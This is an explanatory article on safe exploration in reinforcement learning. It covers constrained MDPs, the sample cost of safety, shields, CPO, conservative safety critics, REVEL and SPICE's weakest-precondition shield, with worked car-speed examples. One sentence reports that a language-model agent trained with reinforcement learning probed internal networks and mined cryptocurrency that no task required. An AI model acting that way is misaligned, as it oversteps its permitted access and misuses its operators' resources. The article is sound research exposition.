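# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: weakest-precondition shields, reward-free exploration and the sample cost of safety

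## What does it mean for a learning agent to explore safely?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions by trying actions and observing what follows. Some of these actions may do damage, such as making a robot fall over or a car hit something. Safe exploration means keeping to a safety constraint while the agent is still learning by trial, as well as afterwards. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda, called safe exploration arguably the most studied of its central topics. Much of the research concerns how to stop a learning agent from doing harm and how much doing so slows its learning.

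### A car with a speed limit

*Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) gives the example of a car that has to reach the far end of a straight road as quickly as possible without exceeding a speed of 1. The *state* describes the present situation, here the car's position and speed. The *action* is the acceleration that the agent chooses at each step. In one step the position grows by 0.1 times the speed, and the speed changes by 0.1 times the acceleration, plus a random disturbance of at most 0.01 in either direction. A car at speed 0.9 that accelerates by 1 therefore ends up at a speed between 0.99 and 1.01, and whether it breaks the limit depends on the disturbance. The agent starts without these formulas and must estimate them from what happens when it drives.

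At each step the agent also receives a *reward*, a number whose total it tries to maximize; for the car this could be the distance covered. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An *episode* is one run of H steps, after which the car returns to the start. States, actions, random transitions and rewards form a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

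To express safety, researchers usually add a second number, the *cost*, and a limit on its total. The result is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, a model that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. The car might incur a cost of 1 at every step on which it is speeding and 0 otherwise. Writing r for reward, c for cost and τ for the limit, the task is to find the policy that solves

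maximise E[r₁ + … + r_H] subject to E[c₁ + … + c_H] ≤ τ.

The E stands for the expected value, an average over everything random in the environment and in the policy. Suppose that the limit on expected cost is 0.05, that a fast policy earns 10 at an expected cost of 0.10, and that a cautious policy earns 6 at no cost. The fast policy violates the constraint on its own. But an agent that tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between the two policies earns 8 on average at an expected cost of exactly 0.05, which the constraint permits, even though half of its episodes use the fast policy. The best policy in a CMDP may have to randomise in this way.

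Kushwaha and colleagues point out that if a penalty for speeding replaces the constraint, someone must choose how much to subtract from the reward. If the penalty is too small, the agent can still speed whenever doing so increases its total reward.

### Why ordinary exploration causes harm

An agent has to explore, because if it always takes the action that currently looks best, it may never discover a better one. Standard exploration methods, such as epsilon-greedy and R-max, do not account for danger. Epsilon-greedy occasionally picks an action at random. R-max treats untried actions as if they were excellent, which steers the agent towards the parts of the environment it has no data on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* adds that more sophisticated exploration could be worse, since a bad plan followed consistently may do more damage than scattered random actions.

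Safe exploration is difficult because the agent learns that an action is bad by taking it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) argue that an agent with no prior knowledge and no model of its environment will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one. They measured the effect in three Atari games, defining a catastrophe for each, such as letting the paddle in Pong drift near the bottom of the screen. Without human oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each of the three games. Large penalties lowered the number, but the rate did not appear to be approaching zero. In Pong, this was because agents that had stopped causing catastrophes gradually forgot what they had learned about them and had to cause more to relearn it.

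A misplaced paddle hurts nobody, but exploration can also go wrong on equipment that matters. *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes how engineers trained a language-model agent on Alibaba's servers, reports that the agent probed internal networks and mined cryptocurrency during reinforcement learning, although none of its tasks required either.

A list of forbidden states would not be enough to prevent this sort of harm, because an action can be harmless when the agent takes it and still lead to a state from which every further action ends badly. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) shows this problem for an agent that has such a list from the start. For example, a car speeding towards a wall has not hit anything yet, but past a certain point it can no longer brake in time. To avoid reaching that point, the agent needs to know how the car responds over several steps,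 which it learns only by driving. Every method with a guarantee therefore starts from some prior knowledge, such as a policy that engineers already trust.

### Three demands that go by the same name

Papers on safe exploration differ in what they ask of the agent, often without much warning to the reader.

The strictest demand is that the agent never enters an unsafe state, in training or afterwards. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven ways of writing a safety constraint, and the most severe requires the cost to stay below a threshold at every step with probability 1. This is the right demand for a robot arm whose motors burn out the first time the torque is too high. Some shields, which check each proposed action and replace any that fail the check, can meet it if their model of the environment is correct. In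 a random environment, it is often impossible to meet. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that an event with even a tiny chance of happening at each moment will happen eventually, so designers often settle for a low probability of harm over a fixed number of steps. Anderson and colleagues also allow some risk in the formal goal of their shielding method, SPICE, which requires every policy during training after the first to have less than a set probability of being in an unsafe state. They exempt the first policy because they assume nothing is yet known about the environment.

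Theoretical work often requires instead that the expected cost stay within the limit in every training episode. In *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy their method, SWEET, runs during exploration has an expected cost of at most τ. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) impose the same condition on robots and simulated vehicles with continuous states.

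Suppose a crash costs 1 and ends the episode, nothing else has a cost, and the limit on expected cost is 0.05. The expected cost is then the probability of a crash, so a policy that crashes in one episode out of twenty meets the limit. An agent that trains with such policies for 1,000 episodes will crash about 50 times (usually between 36 and 64), and the probability that it never crashes is 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in 10²². For a 95% chance of no crash in those 1,000 episodes, the limit would have to be about 0.00005, roughly a thousand times lower.

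The failure probability δ is the chance that the guarantee as a whole fails because the agent saw misleading data, in which case some policy may have exceeded the limit. It is unrelated to those 50 crashes, so making δ smaller does not make the car crash less often. That requires a lower τ.

In the crash example, the expected cost equals the chance of harm because a car can crash only once per episode. A car can speed for many steps in an episode, so for speeding the two can differ. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of entering an unsafe state at least once is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. If each step of speeding costs 1, limiting the expected cost to 0.05 therefore also keeps the chance of any speeding at or below 5%. Limiting the chance of speeding to 5%, however, does not keep the expected cost within 0.05. A car that speeds in one episode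 out of a hundred, for ten steps each time, has only a 1% chance of speeding but an expected cost of 0.10, twice the limit.

The weakest safety requirement applies only to the agent's final policy. An agent could crash in all 1,000 training episodes and still satisfy it, which is acceptable only in a simulator. Liu, Li and Yang (2026) distinguish two versions of this requirement in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*. Under *relaxed feasibility*, the final policy may exceed the cost limit by a small amount, and under *strict feasibility* it may not exceed the limit at all. Strict feasibility still limits only the expected cost, so a strictly feasible policy can also crash. According to Vignola and colleagues, many CMDP algorithms are safe only once they have converged and may violate the constraint before then.

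Some papers do track safety during training but add up the violations over all episodes. Liu and colleagues sum the amounts by which expected cost is above or below the limit, and count only a positive total. With a limit of 0.05, an agent that alternates between a policy with cost 0.10 and one with cost 0 has a total of zero, though half the episodes exceed the limit. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) objects that this lets strict compliance in one episode make up for a violation in another, and it counts only the excesses. The objection seems right for physical systems, because a safe episode does not repair damage from an earlier one. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) gives the example of a robot learning to walk, where each episode is one walk from start to finish and the aim is to avoid damage in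 every one.

The phrase "constraint violation" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean entering an unsafe state or running a policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit. The agent with 50 crashes has 50 violations under the first definition and none under the second, so a claim of "zero violations" means little until the reader knows which definition applies.

### How much data learning takes

*Sample complexity* is the number of episodes, or of single transitions, that suffice to learn a policy of a stated quality with a stated confidence. The accuracy ε is the largest acceptable gap between the expected reward of the agent's final policy and that of the best policy. The failure probability δ is the largest acceptable chance that the gap exceeds ε. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) measures sample complexity as the number of episodes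 an algorithm runs before it stops and recommends a policy that meets these requirements.

In most results the count grows in proportion to 1/ε², because the error in an average of n random observations shrinks like 1/√n. Halving the error therefore takes four times the data. If 10,000 episodes give an accuracy of 0.1, then an accuracy of 0.05 takes 40,000 and an accuracy of 0.01 takes a million. Raising confidence takes much less extra data, because the count usually grows with log(1/δ). Going from a 10% to a 1% chance of failure only doubles that factor.

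An *upper bound* on sample complexity is a number of episodes with which some known algorithm is sure to succeed. A *lower bound* is a number below which no algorithm, however clever, can succeed on every problem of a given size. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues proved a lower bound for learning without a safety constraint. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, and with transition probabilities that may change from step to step, it is of the order of

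(H³SA/ε²) · log(1/δ).

The proof uses a family of problems designed to be hard. The agent waits in a starting state, chooses when to leave, travels to one of many end points and takes one last action there. Every combination of departure time, end point and action leads to a good state or a bad one with equal probability, except one that is slightly more likely to lead to the good state. The agent has to find that combination among roughly HSA candidates. Since the good state gives reward for about H steps, an advantage of ε in total reward corresponds to an advantage of only ε/H in probability. Distinguishing a coin with that small a bias from a fair one takes about H²/ε² tosses, so testing all HSA candidates takes about H³SA/ε².

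The powers of H depend on how rewards are scaled. Here the reward is at most 1 per step, so the total is at most H per episode. If rewards are rescaled so that the total is at most 1 per episode, as Huang and colleagues do, the same bound becomes HSA/ε². Two papers can therefore state equivalent results that appear to differ by a factor of H².

When an upper bound meets a lower bound, we know how much data a problem needs. Theorists often say that the two match when they differ only by logarithmic factors, which the notation Õ leaves out. For learning without constraints, researchers have begun to remove even these factors. In *Closing the Log Gap*, Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026) found the first algorithm whose expected loss of reward during learning matches the lower bound up to a constant, provided that the number of episodes is large enough. They used it to derive a method for finding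 a near-optimal policy, and in some regimes the method's sample complexity matches the bound of Darwiche Domingues and colleagues.

The lower bound for learning without a constraint is therefore a firm baseline for measuring how many extra episodes safety requires, at least when the agent knows what it is rewarded for. If an algorithm that respects a constraint needs no more episodes than this bound, the constraint adds few or none. To prove that safety requires extra episodes, we need a lower bound for the constrained problem that is higher than the number of episodes unconstrained algorithms need. Comparing two upper bounds is less conclusive, because either may be far from the best possible.

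Safe exploration is likely to require more data, because a constraint rules out some actions whose results the agent may need to see to estimate how its environment behaves. For example, a car that must never come near the speed limit gathers little data about driving at that speed, which is what the fastest legal policy does. How much more data does an agent need if it must stay safe while gathering it?

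## How did earlier methods decide whether an action was safe?

To stay safe while it gathers data, an agent needs to tell safe actions from unsafe ones before it tries them. Of four methods from 2017 to 2020, two relied on a model of the environment that engineers wrote in advance, and two learned from the costs and failures the agent encountered during training. SPICE uses ideas from both groups.

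### A shield computed from a specification

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning. Its running example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and must learn to use little energy, without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

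Engineers have to supply a specification and an abstraction. The specification states the safety rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". The abstraction is a coarse model with finitely many states that covers everything the real environment might do. For the tank, it contains little more than the possible flows, which are 1 to 2 litres per second in while the valve is open and 0 to 1 litre per second out. It leaves out the heater, which doesn't affect safety.

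An algorithm turns these two inputs into a game between the agent and the environment. The environment may pick any outcome that the abstraction allows, and the agent loses if a rule is ever broken. Könighofer and colleagues describe how to solve such a game backwards. The algorithm marks the unsafe states, then marks every state from which the environment can force the agent into a marked one, and repeats this until it finds no new ones. The shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the agent out of the marked states.

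For the tank, the resulting shield has two thresholds, both derived from the rules and the flows rather than written down by the engineers. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres could flow in while none flows out. From 93 litres the level can reach 99 at most, but from 94 it could reach 100. When the water is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because once the valve closes, the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve may open again.

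A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the agent's choice when that choice is unsafe. An agent trained with the second method may still propose unsafe actions after training, so the shield has to stay in place.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that, as long as the abstraction covers the real environment, the agent never breaks the specification during or after training, whatever learning algorithm it uses and however badly it is trained. They also proved that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next. In one test, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. The shield took two seconds to compute, and the car never crashed while using it. An unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the simulation.

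The proof holds only if the abstraction covers how the environment really behaves. If the pipe actually delivered 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and flood the tank, and the shield would allow it. Könighofer and colleagues add that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach but consider it unavoidable. They argue that if the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment, there is no way to know which actions to allow without a model.

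### Limiting expected cost at each update

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents CPO, a method that needs no model written in advance. CPO tries to keep the expected cost of every policy in training within the limit τ, and it doesn't block any actions. A violation here means running a policy whose expected cost exceeds τ.

The agent runs its current policy, a neural network, and records the rewards and costs. CPO uses these records to predict how a small change to the network would affect the total reward and the total cost. It then makes the change with the highest predicted reward that keeps the predicted cost within τ and the new policy close to the old one. The policies must be close because the records come from states the old policy visits, so the predictions are unreliable for a policy that visits other states. Sometimes an earlier update has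 raised the cost so far above τ that no permitted change would bring it back within the limit. CPO then updates the policy only to lower the cost.

Achiam and colleagues proved that the expected cost after an update is at most

τ + √(2η) · γM / (1 − γ)².

Here η is the greatest permitted distance between the old and new policies. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, gives less weight to costs further in the future. M is the largest change in expected total cost, across all states, when the agent takes one action from the new policy and then returns to the old one.

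The second term is the possible excess over the limit. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, it is about 1,400 times M. In the earlier crash example, the expected cost can never exceed 1, so even an M of 0.001, which allows an excess of 1.4, makes the bound useless. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update with a firm guarantee, but its steps would be too small to be practical. CPO approximates that update.

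CPO did much better than the bound suggests, keeping the cost close to the limit on simulated tasks with three kinds of robot. The tests also showed how hard it is to replace a constraint with a penalty. In one task, a four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe region. With a penalty coefficient of 1, its cost was very high, and with a coefficient of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

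Even when CPO works as intended, nothing checks an individual action before the agent takes it.

### Learning to overestimate danger

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that checks each action, again without a model written in advance. The agent receives only a signal for whether it has just failed, for instance by falling over. It uses this signal to train a *critic*, a neural network that estimates how likely the agent is to fail if it takes a given action in a given state.

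An ordinary critic may rate a disastrous action as harmless because the agent has hardly tried it. To counter this, training raises the estimated danger of actions that the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the recorded data. The two adjustments roughly cancel for an action that is equally common in both. If the policy favours an action that is rare in the data, the increase outweighs the decrease, and the critic rates the action as more dangerous than the data alone would suggest.

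At each step the agent draws an action from its policy and takes it only if the estimated danger is below a threshold. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times, and if nothing passes it takes the action with the lowest estimate. The threshold is

(1 − γ) · (permitted failure rate − recent failure rate).

With γ = 0.99, a permitted failure rate of 0.03 and a recent rate of 0.01, an action passes only if its estimated danger is at most 0.0002. If the agent has recently failed more often than permitted, the threshold is negative, so no action can pass and the agent takes the least dangerous one it has drawn. The cap of 100 draws keeps training from halting if the critic overestimates danger so much that every action fails the check. But it also means the agent sometimes takes actions that failed, which breaks the theoretical guarantee early in training.

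Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including a robot arm that pushes a block without toppling it and a four-legged robot that learns to walk. The method cut the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods and earned similar or better rewards. A stricter limit reduced failures but slowed learning.

Quite a few failures still occurred even with the permitted rate set to zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training. The average rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues say that zero failures is impossible in their setting, since an agent that learns about danger only from a failure signal has to fail a few times. Their theory shows that failures can become rarer, though. If the limit tightens at the right pace, the total number of failures grows at most with the square root of the amount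 of data, so four times the data brings at most about twice the failures.

### Proofs for neural networks and continuous actions

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) reports that earlier methods with worst-case guarantees had worked only for simple environments with a finite set of actions. The paper's method, REVEL, extended such guarantees to continuous actions, such as setting acceleration or steering angle, and to policies that are partly neural networks. Greg Anderson, the paper's first author, later led the work on SPICE.

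REVEL needs a worst-case model that gives, for each state and action, a set containing every possible next state. For the car, the set covers every speed the random disturbance could produce. REVEL also needs a shield, here a simple backup controller made of linear rules, and an *invariant*. The invariant is a set of states that contains the starting states and no unsafe ones, and that the agent can never leave while the shield is in control, even in the worst case.

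At each step, a neural network proposes an action. If every possible next state lies in the invariant, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, the shield chooses one. Suppose a car's invariant consists of all speeds up to 1 and its shield always brakes. At speed 0.9, the shield allows an acceleration of 0.5 because the car's speed will be at most 0.96. An acceleration of 1 could bring the speed to 1.01, so the shield brakes instead. Checking one step ahead is enough because the shield can keep the car safe indefinitely from any state in the invariant.

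This arrangement avoids the need to verify the neural network itself, which would have been impractical because the best tools at the time could not verify any of the networks from the tests within half an hour.

A fixed shield can hold the agent back, so REVEL updates its shield repeatedly. The network starts as an imitation of the shield and improves through ordinary reinforcement learning while the shield still checks its actions. REVEL then looks for a new shield that matches the improved network as closely as possible and that a verifier can still prove safe. This did better than a fixed shield on 4 of 10 test problems. In a cruise-control task, for example, the agent with the fixed shield slowed down early behind the car in front, while REVEL's agent closed the gap faster and still avoided a crash.

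Anderson, Verma and colleagues also ran CPO on these problems and counted violations in the stricter sense of entering an unsafe state. CPO had violations on 8 of the 10 problems, averaging 9,906 per training run on a pendulum problem. CPO aims only to limit expected cost, so some violations are unsurprising, but thousands per run would be unacceptable on real equipment. REVEL's proof rules out violations as long as the worst-case model is correct.

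The proof takes a lot of computation and manual work. On eight of the ten problems, building shields took up 87% of the training time on average. On one of them, it took about seven hours, while training the network took 16 minutes. Anderson, Verma and colleagues also had to construct the first shield by hand, along with a worst-case model for each problem. They based the models on the physics of each environment and replaced trigonometric functions with straight-line upper and lower bounds. They name the fixed model as a limitation.

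### Given models or learned critics?

Engineers who write a worst-case model have to decide how cautious to make it. Suppose they believe that the random disturbance to the car's speed is at most 0.005, when it can be 0.01. Their safety proof is then invalid, because at speed 0.9 the model permits an acceleration of 0.95, which can take the car to 1.005, over the limit of 1. If they assume 0.05 instead, the proof holds, but the car can no longer hold any speed above 0.95 and earns less reward.

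Good bounds are easy to find for a water tank, but much harder for a legged robot on loose ground or any environment that nobody has measured. Anderson (2023), in *Neurosymbolic Approaches to Safe Machine Learning*, notes that in various robotics applications, engineers can develop a model before collecting any data. For environments that are unknown at the start, he accepts safety with high probability instead of certainty.

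A learned critic avoids this work, but it needs examples of failure. A few are tolerable if failure means briefly breaking a speed limit in a simulator. Bharadhwaj and colleagues give the example of a four-legged robot that falls while learning to run and is too badly damaged to try again. Such a robot may not survive the failures the critic needs to learn from. Overestimating danger reduces the number of failures, but it doesn't show the agent where the real danger lies. Anderson and colleagues object in their SPICE paper that neural predictors of safety can need many potentially unsafe interactions for training and still make approximation errors.

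Engineers can often define the unsafe states in one line, such as "speed above 1". It is harder to write down how actions change the state, but an agent can learn much of this without entering an unsafe state. If a car responds to the accelerator in the same way at all speeds, the agent can learn by driving at 0.3 what will happen at 0.9. SPICE learns a model of the environment from data and computes its shield from that model. Newer shields, such as the one in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also learn their models.

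## How does a weakest-precondition shield choose an action?

Before the agent acts, SPICE checks whether the proposed action leaves a way to stay safe over the next few steps. It uses a method from the 1970s for proving computer programs correct, which starts from the result a program should produce and works backwards to what must be true before the program runs.

### Reasoning backwards through a program

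A precondition is a condition on a program's input that guarantees a desired result. If a program adds 1 to a number x and the result must exceed 0, then x > 5 and x > −1 are both preconditions, but x > 5 needlessly rules out inputs such as 0 and 3. The *weakest precondition* is x > −1, because it admits every input that works.

*Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (Dijkstra, 1975) gives rules for finding weakest preconditions. When an instruction gives x a new value, the weakest precondition is the condition on the result, with the formula for the new value in place of x. If the instruction adds 1 to x, for example, x > 0 becomes x + 1 > 0, or x > −1. For several instructions in a row, the calculation starts with the last one. Suppose a program adds 1 to x and then doubles it, and the result has to exceed 6. Before the doubling, x must exceed 3, so before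 the addition it must exceed 2.

The rules also cover programs that can end in different ways from the same input. A precondition must then guarantee the result in every case. If a program adds either 1 or 2 to x, x still has to exceed −1 to guarantee a result above 0, because the program might add only 1.

### The environment model as a program

Anderson and colleagues treat the agent's model of its environment as a program of this kind. It takes a state and an action, and can output any of the states that might follow. Running it several times in a row, with a new action each time, predicts where a plan could take the agent. The desired result is that every state along the way is safe.

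The safety horizon, k, is the number of steps in the plan. SPICE works backwards through k runs of the model to get a condition on the current state and the k planned actions. The agent knows its current state, so only a condition on the actions remains. SPICE counts a proposed action as safe if the action and at least one sequence of follow-up actions together satisfy this condition.

SPICE only has to learn what happens in a single step. To check a five-step plan, it applies this one-step model five times, and it needs no examples of five-step accidents. Anderson and colleagues consider this the main benefit of their approach.

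The resulting condition is the weakest one for the model, which may differ from the weakest one for the real environment.

### The training loop

SPICE learns the model and the policy together, in rounds. It begins with no data and a random policy, and each round has four steps:

1. The agent acts in the real environment. Its policy proposes actions, and the shield replaces those it judges unsafe.
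2. SPICE adds what happened to its dataset, recording each state, action, reward and next state.
3. It fits the environment model to the enlarged dataset.
4. It improves the policy by letting the agent practise inside the model.

In the first round there is no model, so the random policy acts without a shield. In the tests Anderson describes, SPICE collected ten real episodes for each model update and then 70 simulated ones, so the agent was unprotected for about the first ten episodes. Anderson and colleagues suggest that a cautious initial model, refined as data comes in, could protect the agent during this period.

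The loop comes from model-based policy optimization, which Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) developed in *When to Trust Your Model* to learn from less real data. The method did not address safety. Its main difficulty was that prediction errors build up in simulation, because each predicted state is the starting point for the next prediction. Janner and colleagues first derived a worst-case bound on the effect of these errors, under which the best choice was not to use the model at all. They then measured how well learned models predict, and found that models trained on more data stay more accurate when the policy changes. When they replaced the worst-case errors with the measured ones, the best choice became short simulated runs, each starting from a state the agent had visited in the real environment.

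SPICE keeps this loop and also uses the model in the shield. The shield is active only when the agent acts in the real environment, because breaking a speed limit inside the model harms nobody. Both uses of the model are limited to short predictions for the same reason, and in the tests the shield looked five steps ahead.

### A linear model near the current state

A learned model can be complicated, and computing a weakest precondition through something like a deep neural network is intractable. When the agent is in state x₀ and proposes an action u₀*, the shield therefore begins by replacing the model with a simpler one that is accurate nearby:

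next state = Ax + Bu + c + Δ.

Here x is the list of numbers that describe the state, such as position and speed, and u is the action. The matrices A and B contain the effects of the state and the action on each of these numbers, and c is a constant. The last term, Δ, is an unknown error, each component of which lies between −ε and ε. (This ε has nothing to do with the accuracy ε in sample complexity.)

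The car's formulas are already linear. Its next speed is v + 0.1a, where v is its current speed and a is its acceleration. The value of ε is 0.01.

Now suppose that air resistance also slows the car by 0.02v² at each step. The shield would replace this curve with the straight line that touches it at the current speed. At speed 0.9, this gives a next speed of

0.964v + 0.1a + 0.0162.

The line is exact at speed 0.9. It is off by 0.0002 at speed 1 and by 0.0032 at speed 0.5, so the error is sixteen times as large at four times the distance. Anderson and colleagues say the most important limitation of SPICE is that the linear model is accurate only in a fairly small region, which a long plan may leave.

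For the shield to be reliable, ε has to cover the random disturbance, the errors in the learned model and the error from approximating that model as linear. A large ε makes the shield overcautious, as in a handwritten worst-case model, but here more data can reduce ε. Suppose the car's model has an ε of 0.03 after a little training. At speed 0.9, the shield can then allow an acceleration of at most 0.7, because 0.9 + 0.07 + 0.03 = 1. Once more data reduces ε to 0.01, the shield can allow up to 0.9.

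### Removing the future states one at a time

The shield next writes the safety requirement for every step of the plan as a formula. For a car with a speed limit of 1 and a horizon of two steps, the formula is v₁ ≤ 1 and v₂ ≤ 1, where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds after one and two steps. These speeds are still unknown, so the shield removes them from the formula, starting with v₂.

The shield eliminates future states using Dijkstra's substitution rule. It starts with the last state, replacing it wherever it appears with the linear model's formula for it, which contains the previous state, the action and the error. It then sets the error to its worst value, which is +ε for an upper speed limit, because extra speed could break the limit, and −ε for a minimum speed. The shield then removes each earlier state in the same way, until only the current state and the planned actions remain.

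Safety at every step is a list of requirements joined by "and". Dijkstra's rules let the shield compute the weakest precondition of each requirement separately and join the results with "and", which gives the same condition as treating all the requirements together. Since the model and the requirements are linear, each result is also a linear inequality.

Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding*, describe a successor to SPICE and write out how the worst errors add up. If the safe region is the set of states with pᵀx ≤ b, the prediction for step j has to stay below b by at least

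ε · (‖pᵀ‖₁ + ‖pᵀA‖₁ + … + ‖pᵀAʲ⁻¹‖₁),

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a list of numbers. The powers of A appear because an early error passes through the model again at every later step. For the car's speed, each term in the brackets equals 1, so the required gap grows by 0.01 per step. In an unstable system the gap grows faster. If every deviation grew by 10% at each step, as it might for a pole tipping over, the total would be about 6ε after five steps and 57ε after twenty.

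### The car at speed 0.9

Anderson and colleagues work through the procedure for the car when it is travelling at 0.9 and the horizon is two. The planned accelerations are a₀ and a₁. The shield starts from

v₁ ≤ 1 and v₂ ≤ 1.

The speed v₂ equals v₁ + 0.1a₁ plus an error of at most 0.01. Substituting this formula with the worst error gives

v₁ ≤ 1 and v₁ + 0.1a₁ + 0.01 ≤ 1.

The speed v₁ equals 0.9 + 0.1a₀ plus another error of at most 0.01. Substituting again gives

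0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1 and 0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1,

which simplifies to

a₀ ≤ 0.9 and a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8.

Any plan that meets both conditions keeps the car within the limit for two steps, whatever the disturbance does.

Suppose the agent proposes an acceleration of 1, which breaks the first condition. The shield then looks for the safe plan whose first action is closest to 1. Only the first action counts towards the distance, so a₁ can take any value that keeps the plan safe.

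Anderson and colleagues give the answer as 0.8, and Anderson's later dissertation repeats it. This is correct if the car cannot brake, because a₁ is then never negative and the condition a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8 keeps a₀ at or below 0.8. The paper's diagram shows the safe plans as a triangle, which also fits a car whose accelerations are never negative.

If the car can brake, the largest safe a₀ is 0.9. The shield can follow it with a₁ = −0.1, so the two add up to 0.8. After the first step, the speed is between 0.98 and 1.00. Braking then reduces it by 0.01, and the worst disturbance can raise it back to at most 1.00. A larger a₀ would be unsafe however hard the car braked afterwards, because the speed could exceed the limit in the first step.

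The answer in this example depends on which accelerations are permitted, and those aren't given. Ambadkar and colleagues explicitly include action limits in their version of the problem. The limits matter more as the horizon grows. If the car cannot brake, the largest safe first acceleration is 0.9 for a horizon of one step, 0.8 for two and 0.5 for five. At ten steps it is 0, and at eleven no safe plan exists, because the disturbances alone could add 0.11 to the speed. If the car can brake, the largest safe first acceleration is 0.9 for every horizon, because the car can cancel each disturbance as it comes.

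### Finding the closest safe plan

For a car with one control, a few lines of arithmetic are enough to find the closest safe plan. A robot may have many controls, and SPICE then solves

minimise ‖u₀ − u₀*‖² subject to the linear inequalities on u₀, …, uₖ₋₁.

This is a quadratic program, meaning it minimises a quadratic quantity subject to linear constraints. Standard software solves these quickly, which matters because the shield must solve at least one every time the agent acts, and the agent may act many thousands of times during training. If the proposed action is already part of a safe plan, the smallest possible distance is zero and the shield doesn't change the action.

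SPICE therefore interferes less than a shield that hands control to a backup. When the agent proposes an acceleration of 1 at speed 0.9, the shield from the earlier REVEL example brakes, while SPICE reduces the acceleration to 0.9.

The agent carries out only the first action of the plan. At the next step its policy proposes a new action, and the shield repeats the calculation from the state the agent has reached. Ambadkar and colleagues explain that the later actions only show that a safe continuation exists, and that discarding them keeps the agent free to choose at the next step. In the example with brakes, the car may never carry out the planned braking of −0.1. If the disturbance happens to slow it to 0.98, a proposal of 0 is safe and the shield lets it through.

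The shield must plan several steps ahead because some actions take effect late. The car's acceleration changes its speed after one step but its position only after two. If the constraint is a wall rather than a speed limit, a one-step check gives the same answer for every acceleration.

Even five steps may be too few. Suppose the car is travelling at 0.9, can brake by at most 1 and is not subject to any disturbance. Its speed falls by at most 0.1 per step, so it travels at least another 0.45 before it stops. If the wall is 0.40 away, the car will hit it whatever it does. A five-step shield would not detect this, because with full braking the car travels only 0.35 in five steps. The shield would also allow the car to accelerate by 0.25 on the first step, since full braking from the second step on would bring it exactly to the wall at the fifth.

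*A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) describes a similar device from control engineering that addresses this problem. The filter also searches for a safe plan that begins close to the proposed action, but the plan must end in a *safe terminal set*, a set of states from which the system can stay safe. For the car, this could be every state in which the distance to the wall is greater than the stopping distance. The filter would then reject a plan that ended at speed 0.4 just in front of the wall. If it cannot find a new plan, it can follow the rest of the old one, which leads into the terminal set.

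SPICE has no such requirement, so nobody has to find a terminal set for an environment that the agent is still learning about. But the shield can let the agent reach a state from which no safe plan exists. This could happen in the paper's example if the car had no brakes. After the approved acceleration of 0.8, the speed lies between 0.97 and 0.99. If the first disturbance was positive, the speed would be above 0.98, and two more disturbances of 0.01 could push it over the limit. The shield would then find no safe plan at the next step. When that happens, SPICE uses a simple backup controller, which cannot always keep the agent safe.

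The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) compares these predictive filters with *model predictive shielding*, which simulates a single fixed backup policy after the proposed action. If the simulation fails, the backup takes over. SPICE is closer to the predictive filter because it searches through all plans and changes the proposed action as little as it can.

### Safe regions made of several pieces

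So far, a single list of inequalities joined by "and" has described the safe region. Such a region is a *convex polyhedron*, a shape with flat sides and no dents or holes. The speeds up to 1 form a convex polyhedron, but the floor around a pillar does not. A robot is safe to the left of the pillar, to the right of it, in front of it or behind it. Each of these areas is a convex polyhedron, and the safe region is their union.

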